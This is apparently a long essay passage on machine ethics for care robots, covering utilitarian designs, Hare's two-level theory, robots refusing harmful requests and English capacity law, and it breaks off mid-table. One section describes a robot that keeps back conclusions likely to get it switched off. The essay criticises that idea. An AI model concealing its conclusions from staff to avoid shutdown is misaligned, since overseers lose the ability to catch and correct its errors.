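An obvious objection is that nobody can put numbers on welfare. If John arrives fifteen minutes late to George's wedding and offers him $15 for the inconvenience, George can reasonably be offended, even if the rate is generous. Lucas and Comstock reply that every ethical machine has this problem, including the Andersons', and that patients can rate their pain from 1 to 10 when a doctor insists. But a welfare robot also needs a way to weigh different harms against each other, and a pain rating of 6 doesn't show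 how much pain a patient would accept to avoid being deceived.

### HedonMed and the two levels

Lucas and Comstock call the imagined robot that follows this theory HedonMed. It takes in everything relevant about a situation, finds all the satisficing options and acts on any one of them. Unlike a person, it doesn't get tired, take short cuts or favour relatives. They concede that the technology does not exist yet, and that even a mature HedonMed would sometimes lack enough time or information. For those cases they borrow from R. M. Hare, a British philosopher who divided moral thinking into two levels.

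In his 1978 lecture *Moral Conflicts*, Hare describes two extreme characters. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, so he can survey the consequences of every option in an instant and needs no rules. The prole, named after the proles in George Orwell's *1984*, cannot reason about morality at all and has to take simple principles from other people. According to Hare, everyone is a mix of both, to different degrees and at different times.

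Hare calls the archangel's kind of thinking *critical*. He holds that a moral judgement about one situation commits a person to the same judgement about every exactly similar situation, including those in which they are in somebody else's place. A nurse who thinks it right to hide Edith's pill must therefore accept the same treatment for herself if she had Edith's body, wishes and fears. Hare concludes that the only acceptable judgement is the one that does best, on balance, for everyone involved, which is what an act utilitarian would choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, this argument attracted almost as much scepticism as attention, because it seems to derive a whole moral theory from the logic of the word "ought".

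*Intuitive* thinking relies on simple principles, such as keeping promises and not lying. People need them because they are often in a hurry and easily bias their calculations in their own favor. They use *critical* thinking to choose the principles. The best set is the one whose acceptance brings people's actions closest to an archangel's. Unusual cases don't refute a principle chosen this way. If seat belts reduce injuries in 95% of severe collisions and increase them in 5%, it is still rational to wear one. Likewise, one resident who would have been better off with a hidden pill doesn't refute a rule against hiding pills.

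The encyclopedia also distinguishes the good that comes of *carrying out* a principle from the good that comes of *trying* to. The rule "Hide the pill only if she will never find out" might do well if a robot followed it perfectly. But a robot that tries to follow it will sometimes misjudge what Edith notices, so the blunter rule "Never hide pills" may do more good in practice.

Varner (2012), in *Personhood, ethics, and animal cognition*, develops Hare's theory and calls its everyday principles "intuitive level system" (ILS) rules. Delon, in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism*, points out that these rules include professional ethics and the law as well as personal and common morality. For a care robot, the rules would include nursing codes and the law on consent.

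HedonMed uses ILS rules as a stopgap. If its internal clock indicates that it can't finish a calculation in time, it acts on the relevant rule and keeps calculating. Once it has the time or information it lacked, it follows the result instead of the rule. The rule doesn't set a precedent for later decisions.

Hare's own rules are harder to put aside. He imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the guards. He is sure that he ought to lie, but he feels guilty, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. He therefore objects to the phrase "rules of thumb", which engineers and gunners use for time-savers that nobody minds breaking. Lucas and Comstock use the phrase anyway, and it fits HedonMed's rules well. They also quote Varner's view that people who have absorbed ILS rules hesitate to break them even when clear critical thinking favours it, whereas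 HedonMed does not hesitate.

A utilitarian can answer that hesitation protects people from their own selfish reasoning, and that a robot has no selfish reasons. But a robot can also go wrong through ignorance. Hare says that people have to know themselves to tell how far they can trust themselves to play the archangel. HedonMed drops a rule when its calculation is complete, but a complete calculation can still rest on a bad guess about how Edith feels.

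### The refused pill and the morphine

Lucas and Comstock work through the Andersons' reminder case with their own figures for EthEl. When Edith has gone an hour without her pill and could safely wait longer, a reminder scores (0, 0, −1) on non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, a total of −1. Giving no reminder scores (0, 0, 2), a total of 2, so EthEl stays quiet. As harm gets closer, the scores for a reminder rise to (1, 1, −1) and then to (2, 2, −1), a total of 3, and EthEl reminds her.

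This is a misleading picture of EthEl, because the Andersons' learned principles compare actions duty by duty and don't add up the scores. Lucas and Comstock also describe EthEl as ending its calculation once it reaches a conclusion that contradicts a prima facie duty. That can't be right for a program built for dilemmas in which either action may violate some duty. However, the two robots differ in what they treat as final.

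| Stage | EthEl | HedonMed |
|---|---|---|
| Edith refuses and little is at stake | Accepts the refusal for now | Follows a similar ILS rule and starts calculating |
| Harm gets closer | Reminds her, then notifies the overseer when its principle favours that | Does much the same if it is still calculating |
| The robot has all the information it needs | Applies the same principle to the new scores | Replaces the rule with any option that yields enough welfare |
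| Ethicists disagree with the result | The principle needs correcting | Their disagreement is one more fact to take into account |

Lucas and Comstock say their theory leads to the same decision as the duty-based one in this case. The agreement is weak evidence for their theory, because they would set HedonMed's initial values to match expert opinion. They expect the two robots' decisions to diverge later, perhaps dramatically, but they don't work through a case of refusal where that happens.

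The invented figures for the pill in the jam illustrate this. Hiding the pill came out slightly better than accepting Edith's refusal if the risk of discovery was 10%, and worse if it was 20%. An ILS rule against deception would protect her until HedonMed had an estimate of that risk. Once it settled on 10%, HedonMed would hide the pill because doing so had the better total.

Lucas and Comstock illustrate the fallback with a hospice patient who is in pain from wasted muscles and bedsores and is deciding whether to start morphine. The patient thinks the relief clearly makes it worthwhile. A relative argues that morphine will cloud the patient's mind, spoil the last days, set a poor example for the family and replace courage with chemicals. Other relatives reply that this underestimates the pain, that doctors widely prescribe morphine in such cases because it also eases fear, and that addiction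 hardly matters with so little time left. After hearing both sides, the patient no longer knows what to think.

Nobody in the room can settle the facts, so the patient may fall back on ILS rules. Lucas and Comstock suggest a rule that nobody has to endure "unnecessary pain and suffering" and a rule to take whatever the doctor prescribes. Both favour the morphine. Accepting it seems right, but neither rule is enough to show that. The relative's point was that the pain might be worth bearing, so calling it "unnecessary" assumes the answer. The rule about doctors would also require Edith to take her blood pressure pill. The choice of rules therefore determines whether a fallback protects or undermines a patient's refusal. This choice matters a great deal in a hospice, because the patient may die before anyone completes the calculation.

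### Utilibot, an earlier design

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) had already sketched how a home robot might calculate welfare. Utilibot would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter while watching its user for signs of a heart attack or stroke. It was a design on paper, and Cloos planned three versions.

Critics such as Varner had argued that no machine could run on utilitarianism, because it can't calculate every consequence of its actions for everyone affected for all time. Cloos replied that they had mistaken a criterion for a procedure, since total welfare determines which action is right but the robot can choose by a different method. Utilibot's method is decision theory, which selects the action with the highest expected utility given the robot's current beliefs.

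The distinction doesn't remove the computational cost by itself, because expected utility also takes a lot of calculating. Cloos makes the problem manageable by shrinking it. Utilibot 1.0 has one user and three household tasks, lives in a laboratory home full of sensors, and measures welfare by vital signs alone. Its software has four parts:

- The User Network estimates the user's state of health from vital signs, symptoms, risk factors and medical history.
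- The Environment Network keeps a map of hazards, such as wet floors, gas and cleaning products.
- The Decision Network adds the robot's possible actions and gives each outcome a utility, from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs. A fever of 104°F might score −800.
- The Planner works out the best action for every state the robot could find itself in, taking later steps into account.

In state *s*, the robot chooses the action *a* that maximises the sum of T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × U(*s′*) over all possible next states *s′*. T is the probability that the action leads to *s′*, and U is the long-term utility of *s′*. Suppose that mopping now carries a 2% chance that the user slips, scored at −600, and that every other outcome scores 0. Mopping now is worth 0.02 × (−600) = −12. If waiting for the user's nap cuts the chance of a slip to 0.1%, mopping later is worth −0.6, so the robot waits.

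The Planner outputs a list of what to do in each state, which looks a lot like a set of rules. In Hare's terms, the critical thinking happens in advance and the robot then acts on the results. These rules are far more specific than "Don't lie", but they can harm the patient if the numbers behind them are wrong, even when the Planner calculates correctly. For a suspected stroke, for example, Cloos would have Utilibot hand over an aspirin. Doctors want a brain scan first, because some strokes come from bleeding, which aspirin can make worse.

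Utilibot 1.0 would take Edith's refusal into account only if it showed up in her vital signs. Version 2.0 would add pleasure and pain, using a questionnaire about how healthy the user feels. Version 3.0 would aim at something closer to happiness and take a second person into account, which Cloos thought would require game theory.

### One patient or everyone

Utilibot 1.0 has a single user, so it has no conflicting duties to different people, but HedonMed does. Lucas and Comstock say that patients will trust care robots only if the robots always put their own patients' welfare first. They later describe Paul, who has a small, tolerable pain, and Peter, who is nearby and will die without the same medicine. A doctor who follows their theory gives the medicine to Peter without hesitation, because everyone's utility counts equally. By the same reasoning, HedonMed would not put Paul first even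 if he were its patient.

The best answer to this is in Hare's essay on psychiatrists, who have duties both to their patients and to the rest of society, as summarised in Johnstone's (1987) review of the collection *Psychiatric Ethics*. Hare argues that everyone's interests, impartially considered, are likely to be better served if psychiatrists absorb the principle of doing their best for their own patients. The relationship between psychiatrist and patient does so much good that destroying it would probably do more harm than any single departure from it could make up for. The same could hold for robots, because residents who know that a robot may leave them whenever it is more useful elsewhere will rely on it less and tell it less.

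Johnstone finds Hare's case for loyalty inadequate. As he reads it, the case rests on the lack of time and information in real decisions, and people can have both at the critical level. The objection is even stronger against HedonMed, which replaces its rules when it has enough time and information, so loyalty to Edith would be another temporary rule. A utilitarian can include the damage to trust in every calculation, but this protects Edith only when somebody would notice the disloyalty.

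The Peter and Paul case is also too easy. Most nurses would take a painkiller from a patient in mild discomfort to save a life, and few people would call that disloyal. In a harder case, a robot skips Edith's bath every evening because five residents in the lounge each enjoy its company a little. Grau (2009), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, helps explain what is wrong with that.

Grau separates two objections to utilitarianism. One comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man first has to check that morality permits him to prefer his wife, he has, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". Grau thinks this objection has little force against robots, because their designers can leave out the personal attachments that impartial morality would damage. The other objection concerns the people affected by the decision.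 Utilitarianism allows one person to be made to suffer if others gain enough, and it makes no difference to that person whether a human or a robot made the calculation. Grau concludes that robots should not treat humans as utilitarians would.

A two-level utilitarian would reply that, as Delon notes, good ILS rules already include strong constraints against harming persons. This is a fair defence of Hare, whose rules give way only in exceptional circumstances, but a much weaker defence of HedonMed, whose rules give way whenever a calculation is complete.

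The case of Peter and Paul also reveals a problem with the definition of satisficing. Taking the medicine from Paul would make him somewhat unhappy, and leaving it with him would let Peter die, so neither option is good enough. The permissible set is therefore empty, even though taking the medicine is obviously better. The flaw is in the published chapter as well as the draft, since Bauer, who has proposed his own two-level utilitarian machine, quotes the same definition from the chapter.

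Lucas and Comstock can avoid this problem because they also say that a choice is right if no informed, reasonable person who accepts the equal worth of all could reject it. Paul couldn't reasonably refuse to bear a tolerable pain so that Peter can live. But this test depends on what each person could object to, and Edith could reasonably object to losing her bath to make five people slightly happier. Utilitarians who don't want that result can drop the no-cost clause and call an option good enough when its *total* welfare is high enough. That position is consistent, but Grau's objection still applies to it.

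### Autonomy as a part of welfare

Under HedonMed's principle, the duty to respect autonomy "is satisfied whenever welfare is satisficed". Lucas and Comstock argue that no informed, reasonable person would accept a loss of autonomy that was not in her best interests overall. That is probably true, but it only rules out interference that does Edith no good. She may still have a legitimate complaint about interference that benefits her, which is the kind that makes people worry about paternalism.

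Their explanation of why autonomy matters makes the problem worse, because they write that a *feeling* of being in control is critical to a life well lived. Edith keeps that feeling if she never finds out about the pill in her jam, even though she has lost control over whether she takes it.

A utilitarian has two good replies. The first is that people usually know better than a machine what makes them happy, and secrets in a care home tend to come out, so a careful calculation will rarely favour deception. The second is to give up hedonism and count the satisfaction of preferences instead, as Hare's own utilitarianism does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Edith's preference not to be deceived goes unsatisfied whether or not she ever learns of the hidden pill. The second reply is better because it treats hiding the pill as bad in itself.

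Even then, a large enough benefit outweighs the patient's preference. In one MedEthEx case, a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds. He will probably die without it and might live happily for decades with it, so a welfare calculation could well favour treating him against his will. Lucas and Comstock set aside the question of how far a machine's decisions must agree with a patient's religious views, but they say HedonMed will violate autonomy on the rare occasions when welfare requires it. By contrast, EthEl, as they understand it, never overrides a fully autonomous patient.

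### Answers the robot keeps to itself

Lucas and Comstock expect HedonMed's conclusions to become less intuitive as it learns, and they warn that doctors will stop using it if they find its advice too strange. HedonMed therefore takes their reactions into account. If a decision is so shocking that everyone involved would agree to shut HedonMed down, it has a decisive reason not to return that decision. In the meantime, it may be able to persuade experts of its less shocking conclusions and help bring about social change.

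There is a reasonable utilitarian case for this, because future patients lose the robot's help if it is switched off. Doctors also keep some unorthodox opinions to themselves to avoid losing their patients' trust, and keeping quiet about a conclusion is different from secretly acting on it.

The staff most need to check the conclusions that are most likely to horrify them. Suppose HedonMed has badly underestimated how much residents mind finding pills in their food. If it recommends hiding pills there, a nurse will object and somebody may discover the faulty estimate. If it withholds the recommendation until the staff seem more receptive, the error remains and affects its other decisions.

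Two-level utilitarians could fix this with a strict rule that the robot must report all its conclusions and never treat the prospect of being switched off as a reason for silence. Hare's method supports such a rule, because staff who can see a robot's mistakes will correct more of them. But HedonMed would have to follow the rule even when a completed calculation favoured silence, so at least one of its rules could not be a stopgap.

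## A user asks for something that will harm him

Edith refuses something that would do her good, and a robot can respect her refusal by doing nothing. When a user asks for something that will harm him, the robot can respect his request only by carrying it out, and it then helps to cause whatever follows.

### Emma and Jack

The Open Roboethics Institute, a think tank on robot ethics, published the results of its poll *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* in 2015. The poll describes two requests of this kind. Emma is 68 and an alcoholic. She is too frail to fetch things or cook, so a care robot does both. Her doctor has advised her to quit drinking, but she orders the robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and a stroke has left him unable to move the right side of his body. His doctor wants him to eat healthily to lower the risk of another stroke, but he orders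 his robot to bring him junk food.

In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said that a robot should comply at least some of the time if the patient owned it. Fewer than half said so if someone else owned it, such as a hospital or a relative. The numbers answering "sometimes" and "often" hardly changed. Most of the change was from one extreme to the other, and almost half of the people who wanted the patient's own robot to obey every time wanted a robot owned by someone else never to obey. Yet when the institute asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

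The poll drew only 325 responses, so the exact shares are weak evidence about the general public, but the shift is large. It is also puzzling, because alcohol does the same damage to Emma's liver whoever owns the robot. A robot that calculated only welfare would therefore mostly ignore ownership.

In their comments, some respondents put the patient's command first, some put the patient's health first, and some wanted a compromise. One suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey. Another suggested that the patient and doctor go through the programming together.

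### What four rules recommend

| Rule | Emma's drink | Jack's junk food |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the user | Fetch it | Fetch it |
| Kantian respect | Fetch it or refuse openly, but never trick her | The same |
| Take no part in harm | Refuse | Refuse if it feeds a dangerous habit |
| Maximise welfare | Depends on whether refusing helps her stop | Probably offer a healthier meal he likes |

A robot that always obeys Emma only does the fetching for her, so the responsibility stays with her. Such a robot is easy to program and predict, but it would also bring her the drink if she were confused or had already had ten.

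Kantian respect for Emma doesn't oblige the robot to fetch the bottle. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant holds that people decide for themselves what makes them happy, but that others may refuse to provide it unless the person has a right to it. A teacher in the same book asks a pupil whether he would keep supplying a drunkard with wine, and the pupil says no. Emma does have a stronger claim on a robot that she bought herself. Respect also rules out watering down her gin or telling her that there is none left.

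A duty not to take part in harm concerns the robot's own actions. The robot would refuse to bring the bottle, but the duty gives it no reason to stop a neighbour from bringing one. Unlike a drinker turned away by a barman, Emma can't go to a shop instead, so if the robot is her only help, its refusal amounts to a ban. Refusal can also cause harm, because a heavily dependent drinker who stops suddenly may have seizures and even die.

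The welfare calculation depends on how far ahead the robot looks. In an invented example, one drink gives Emma pleasure scored at +3 and expected harm scored at −5, for a total of −2. Refusing upsets her, scored at −4, but has a 0.5% chance of getting her to give up drinking, scored at +200. That chance adds 1, for a total of −3. Fetching the drink has the higher total, so the robot should fetch it.

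Now suppose Emma asks once a day for 30 days. Fetching every drink totals −60. Refusing every time scores −120 for upset, plus 80 if a month of refusals has a 40% chance of getting her to give up, for a total of −40. A robot that considers one request at a time will fetch all 30 drinks, although refusing all 30 would be better. Utilibot's Planner, which takes later steps into account, would avoid this mistake, but only if somebody could estimate the 40% chance. A realistic calculation would also need to include the danger of sudden withdrawal and the chance that she finds another supplier.

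Jack's case is easier than Emma's in one respect, because her doctor would not accept any version of what she is asking for. Jack has to eat something, and the robot cooks for him, so it can look for a meal that he enjoys and his doctor accepts.

### Duty is not obedience

*Ethical framework of assistive devices* (Mansouri, Goher and Hosseini, 2017) explains deontology with a similar request, in which an older person asks a robot for a painkiller he is allergic to. The paper concludes that a deontological robot has to give it to him, because it must follow rules whatever the consequences, whereas a consequentialist robot would look for another way to relieve his pain.

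This argument confuses duty with obedience. The robot has to hand over the painkiller only if its rules require it to give users whatever they ask for and no stronger rule forbids it. Neither Kant nor Ross proposed such rules. Ross's list of duties includes non-maleficence but not obedience. "Never give a patient a drug he is allergic to" is itself a deontological rule. Even the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which Mansouri and colleagues list in the same article, require a robot to obey orders only when obeying would not injure anyone.

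A theory can take harm into account without ranking actions by their outcomes. Deontologists, for example, can say that poisoning a patient is the wrong kind of act. The mistake probably comes from overlooking this.

A consequentialist might also build an obedient robot, on the grounds that robots that second-guess their users do more harm overall. The two theories lead to different decisions in less obvious cases. Suppose the patient is in agony, his allergy causes only a mild rash, and the robot has no other drug. A consequentialist robot would give him the painkiller. A robot with an absolute rule against allergens would refuse, and a robot built on Ross's duties would have to weigh the rash against the pain.

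The allergic patient also differs from Emma in what he knows and wants. He wants pain relief and presumably doesn't want an allergic reaction, so reminding him of the allergy will probably end the disagreement. Emma may fully understand how alcohol is harming her and still want the drink.

### The case for putting autonomy above safety

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, argue that a robot should normally let people take such risks. They worked on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted Care-O-bot, a robot that fetches and carries, as a companion for frail older people who live alone and have decision-making capacity. They hold that its design should promote six values:

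- autonomy: setting one's own goals in life and deciding how to reach them
- independence: carrying out those decisions without relying on others
- enablement: having access to whatever those goals require
- safety: avoiding pain and injury without difficulty
- privacy: living as one chooses without being watched
- social connectedness: seeing friends and family regularly, and meeting new people safely if one wants to

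The argument starts from how people treat younger adults. A man of 45 may eat badly or choose friends his family dislikes, and nobody may stop him for his own good. Old age doesn't by itself take away the ability to decide. Younger people who are forgetful or can't walk far still run their own lives, so older people with capacity have the same right to make mistakes and live with the results.

Sorell and Draper argue that autonomy may take priority over safety when the worst likely result is minor or at least survivable. They reply to the objection that safety comes first because the dead have no autonomy by pointing out that not every threat to safety leads to major injury. If someone would rather have bruises for a week than use a walking frame, the robot should let her switch off its reminders about the frame. Sorell and Draper concede that a fall is more serious at 90 than at 45, but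 they want a high threshold for intervening because a cautious robot could otherwise object to almost everything a very old person does.

Sorell and Draper do allow exceptions. Amanda and Noel Sharkey had asked what a lifting robot should do if its user told it to drop him from a high balcony. Sorell and Draper think it should refuse even if he decided freely and competently, because a robot could not normally tell that he had. They think it should also stop what it is doing if his vital signs suddenly change. They add that a human helper who respected his autonomy would do the same, since death and medical emergencies destroy or disrupt autonomy.

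The cases of Emma and Jack fall between those of the bruise and the balcony. Sorell and Draper mention robots that help a user eat, drink or smoke too much, and compare such cases to familiar disputes in public health, but don't say what the robot should do.

One objection to Sorell and Draper's argument is that it protects people from interference without giving them a right to help. Johnston (2022), in *Ethical Design and Use of Robotic Care of the Elderly*, describes a robot that stops an older person from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. This prevents a fall but compromises her autonomy and dignity. Declining to fetch Emma's gin is milder, and no 45-year-old has a right to have a nurse bring him gin. Sorell and Draper can reply that the 45-year-old can fetch it himself, and that they want technology to make up for this kind of physical decline. The reply is persuasive if the robot's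 job is to do what Emma physically no longer can, but less so if its job is to nurse her.

A second objection is that when dependent people take risks, their carers share the consequences and may have to give up work or sleep after an avoidable injury. Sorell and Draper reply that their robot is for people with only moderate physical disability, and that carers who want a veto must justify it. Emma and Jack are more disabled than that, so the reply applies less well to them.

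Addiction raises a further problem because Emma may want a drink and also want to stop wanting one. It is then unclear which desire a robot would respect by obeying her.

### What older people and carers thought

Draper and Sorell held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK to see whether others agreed with their ranking (*Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, 2016). The 123 participants were older people, informal carers such as relatives, and professional carers. They discussed four invented cases. In one, Louis, a 75-year-old who falls about once a week, uses his robot to play online poker. His daughters-in-law want the robot to block the poker site and to alert them whenever he falls.

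Participants generally put autonomy first, except when there was a risk of serious harm. Most wanted the robot to call for help if Louis stayed on the floor, even if he objected, though he could have some time to get up and might choose whom it called. They readily accepted reminders to take medicine. Using a robot to stop people smoking, drinking or eating badly was more controversial, because participants doubted that a robot should limit anyone's freedom to risk his own health. Draper and Sorell concluded that safety might matter more than they had supposed. Because they had written the cases to bring out conflicts between their six values, the discussions are weaker evidence that no other value matters.

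Participants often judged the robot by the role they gave it. Those who saw it as a servant expected it to obey Louis, while one who saw it as a nurse thought it should not offer him poker. This may explain the effect of ownership in the poll. People may see a robot that Emma bought as her servant, and one that the hospital sent home with her as a nurse.

Some participants also assumed that the user had agreed to certain limits before the robot arrived, and thought it fair to hold him to them. For Emma, such an agreement could settle which of her conflicting wishes counts. While sober, she could tell the robot to refuse her a third drink, however much she later insisted. The robot would then be following a rule that she had made herself. The agreement would be a much less convincing reason to refuse her if she had accepted it only because the alternative was a care home.

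In *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) report the same groups' views on Marie, who has leg ulcers and needs to walk more. She has the robot bring her drinks, although her nurse wants her to go to the kitchen with it. Most participants again favoured obedience, but carers made an exception for people with cognitive impairments. Bedaf and colleagues point out that if the robot obeys, Marie may lose the strength she needs to go on living at home. A robot designed only to protect her autonomy would therefore still have to decide how much of her freedom today to give up for more next year, which requires comparing outcomes.

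### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dog training has given robot designers a different way to handle dangerous requests. Trainers teach the dogs to disobey an order to cross the road when a car is coming. Mirsky and Stone (2021) note in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* that most research had defined a good assistive robot as one that complies with commands. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) apply the dogs' kind of disobedience to care in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, a proposal they wrote for a competition at a major robotics conference.

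In one example, Mohammed, a care home resident with respiratory problems and depression, misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to bring his bag from another room. The robot then works through five steps.

1. **Global objectives.** It starts from standing goals, here the physical and mental health of the people in the home.
2. **Local objectives.** It works out what the user wants now. Mohammed wants to relax.
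3. **Plan recognition.** It infers how he means to do that. The robot knows of three ways to relax: chewing gum, meditating and smoking. It offers gum that is already in the room, and when he still insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants a cigarette.
4. **Consistency check.** It compares the plan with the global objectives. Smoking could worsen his breathing, but a refusal could worsen his depression.
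5. **Mediation.** It looks for a response that resolves the conflict. It might say that it can't bring the bag and suggest gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse. A visitor who made the same request might get only a reminder that the home forbids smoking.

The procedure could implement either a deontological or a consequentialist rule. A designer could make "Never bring a resident cigarettes" a strict global objective, which would exclude the plan whatever its benefits. If the objective were instead Mohammed's overall health, the robot would have to weigh the effect on his lungs against the effect on his mood. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves this choice to designers. They propose testing it in simulations and role-playing games but report no trial.

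The third step is the weakest. Paster and colleagues admit that the bag might contain a phone that Mohammed wants to use to relax. In that case, the robot would have refused him his own bag because its list of ways to relax was too short, when it could have asked him what was in the bag.

They also concede that they assume Mohammed wants to stay healthy, when he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his. The comparison with guide dogs fails here. A handler wants to cross the street alive and doesn't know about the car, so the dog disobeys to serve the handler's own goal. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models this situation as a game between a human and an assistant who know different things about the consequences of the available actions. The allergic patient fits the model well if he has forgotten his allergy. But if Emma knows the risks and accepts them, the robot has nothing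 to warn her about, and its disobedience is paternalism.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, accepts this limit for now and proposes that researchers start with fully cooperative settings, such as guide robots, in which human and machine have the same objectives. Work on care homes can't assume shared objectives for long, because residents and staff often want different things.

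### Who gets the last word

A robot that refuses may be wrong, so somebody needs a way to overrule it. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) discuss a robot that refuses to bring an alcoholic a beer, which they call a "clash of autonomy". They argue that a robot must give reasons for any refusal, and that the user should then be able to override a refusal that protects only himself, but not one that protects other people. To override a refusal, he must show that he has the authority and accept liability for the result.

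Under this scheme, Emma would hear the robot's reasons and could then insist on her drink, much as one respondent to the poll suggested. Mohammed could not insist on smoking indoors, because other residents would breathe the smoke.

Slavkovik and colleagues are not entirely consistent about danger to the user. They also say that the blind owner of a robot guide dog should not be able to send it in front of a speeding car, even though the owner is the one in danger. The two positions are compatible if a user may accept a risk that he understands but may not order an immediate disaster that he can't see. He has to understand the risk he is accepting, and someone with dementia may not. The scheme therefore needs a test of capacity, which the law already has.

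### How the law binds human carers

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions about people who may be unable to decide for themselves. Carers must presume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that he lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help him decide before treating him as unable to do so, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that he lacks capacity.

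A person lacks capacity to make a decision if he has an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain and, because of it, is unable to do one or more of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision by any means. Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that this test applies to a specific decision at a particular time. Emma might be able to decide what to have for dinner but not whether to sell her house, and she might lack capacity at midnight but regain it by morning.

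Alcoholism alone does not show that she lacks capacity. She probably passes the test if she can explain what drinking is doing to her and why she would rather keep drinking. The hardest question is whether a craving can be strong enough to stop her weighing a danger she understands. For Jack, the duty to help matters more. A stroke that paralyses the right side of the body has damaged the left side of the brain, which handles language in most people. If he struggles to speak, carers have to try pictures or gestures before they conclude that he can't decide.

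Carers who have to make a decision about someone's care or treatment under the Act face four questions in order.

1. Can the person make this decision, with help if necessary? If so, his decision stands, however unwise.
2. If not, did he validly refuse this treatment in advance, while he still had capacity? If so, the refusal stands.
3. If not, what is in his best interests?
4. Could a less restrictive option achieve the same purpose as effectively?

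Rules settle the first two questions, and nobody may override the answers to get a better outcome. Only the answer to the third question depends on outcomes. An act utilitarian would start with that question for everyone.

Even the third question involves more than calculating the effects on the person's health. Carers must consider his past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and where practicable they must consult people close to him. They must also consider whether he is likely to regain capacity, in which case they may be able to postpone the decision.

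Further conditions apply to restraint, which includes using or threatening force to make someone do what he resists, and restricting his movement whether or not he resists. A carer must reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that restraint is both in his best interests and necessary to prevent harm to him. The restraint must also be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. A nurse who used a robot to block a resident's doorway would have to meet the same conditions.

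An adult with capacity can refuse a specified treatment in advance, and doctors must respect a valid refusal that covers the situation, even if they think treatment would be better for him. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if his life is at risk. The man in MedEthEx's antibiotic case could protect his religious objection in this way. The rule covers only refusals of treatment. If Edith had trained one of Misselhorn's moral avatars ten years ago, her answers would be evidence of her wishes, but most would not bind anyone.

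Emma's right to make unwise decisions is limited in the same way. It stops carers from pouring away her gin for her own good, but it doesn't oblige a nurse to buy her more. English law lets patients refuse treatment but gives them no right to demand it, which is close to Kant's view of the drunkard and his wine.

A robot could follow this order of questions, but the first, whether the user is able to decide, takes judgement. Under the presumption of capacity, the robot would start by assuming he is, and call a nurse or relative if something suggested otherwise. Sorell and Draper's balcony robot does the reverse and refuses because it can't tell whether the user is competent. The difference is defensible because a mistake on the balcony can't be undone, unlike most mistakes about a single drink.

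### Will and preferences instead of best interests

The main objection to this scheme comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK ratified in 2009. The article recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states should stop letting others decide for disabled adults on the basis of best interests. If nobody can find out what a person wants even after serious efforts, the committee asks that decisions follow the best interpretation of his will and preferences.

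On this view, the Act's first step, a test of capacity, is already unfair. A banker who passes the test may drink himself to death, while a man with dementia who fails it may have to live as others think best. The committee would offer both men support and let both keep the right to decide.

Defenders of the Act reply that best interests now depends heavily on what the person wants. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness refused the amputation of a badly infected foot. The judge found that he lacked capacity but went to meet him. He ruled that operating against the man's wishes would not be in his best interests, although he would probably die without the operation. Critics can answer that the man still had to rely on a sympathetic judge.

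Parliament has not adopted the committee's position. In 2017 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that decision-makers give particular weight to a person's wishes and feelings. A 2019 amending Act changed the rules on depriving people of their liberty but not the best-interests test. In May 2024 the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* still began with the presumption of capacity. The convention is a treaty that Parliament has not made part of domestic law, so English courts apply the Act where the two conflict.

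Replacing best interests would still require judgement, because a person's will and preferences can conflict. When Edith refuses her pill because she thinks the nurse is poisoning her, her preference is not to take it, but her will may be to stay alive and in charge of her own body. A supporter of Article 12 might have someone Edith trusts bring the pill in its sealed packet. This step would also be preferable under the Act, because it helps her decide and is less restrictive. If she still refuses, a carer acting in her best interests may override her if the danger is great enough, while a carer following the committee has to work out what she would want if she were not afraid.

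## A robot that simulates the outcome of each action

A carer who is thinking of overriding Edith has to predict what will happen to her if they don't. The robots described so far either leave most of this prediction to people, as Nao does, or exist only as designs, like HedonMed and Utilibot. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, has worked with several colleagues on robots that predict the results of their own actions by simulating them. These robots mostly predict who will end up where, which is enough to prevent some accidents.

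### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the part that makes the predictions a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can work without it, and repeats the same steps all the time:

1. Copy the current positions and movements of the robot and everyone nearby into a simulation.
2. Simulate one of the robot's possible next actions.
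3. Score how dangerous the result is for the robot and for each person.
4. Do the same for every other possible action.
5. Compare the scores using a safety rule and an ethical rule, and pass the result to the controller.

Suppose a person is about to walk into a hole, and a robot nearby has four possible moves. Each outcome has a score of 0 if it is safe, 4 if it is a low-speed collision and 10 if it is a probably fatal fall.

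| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
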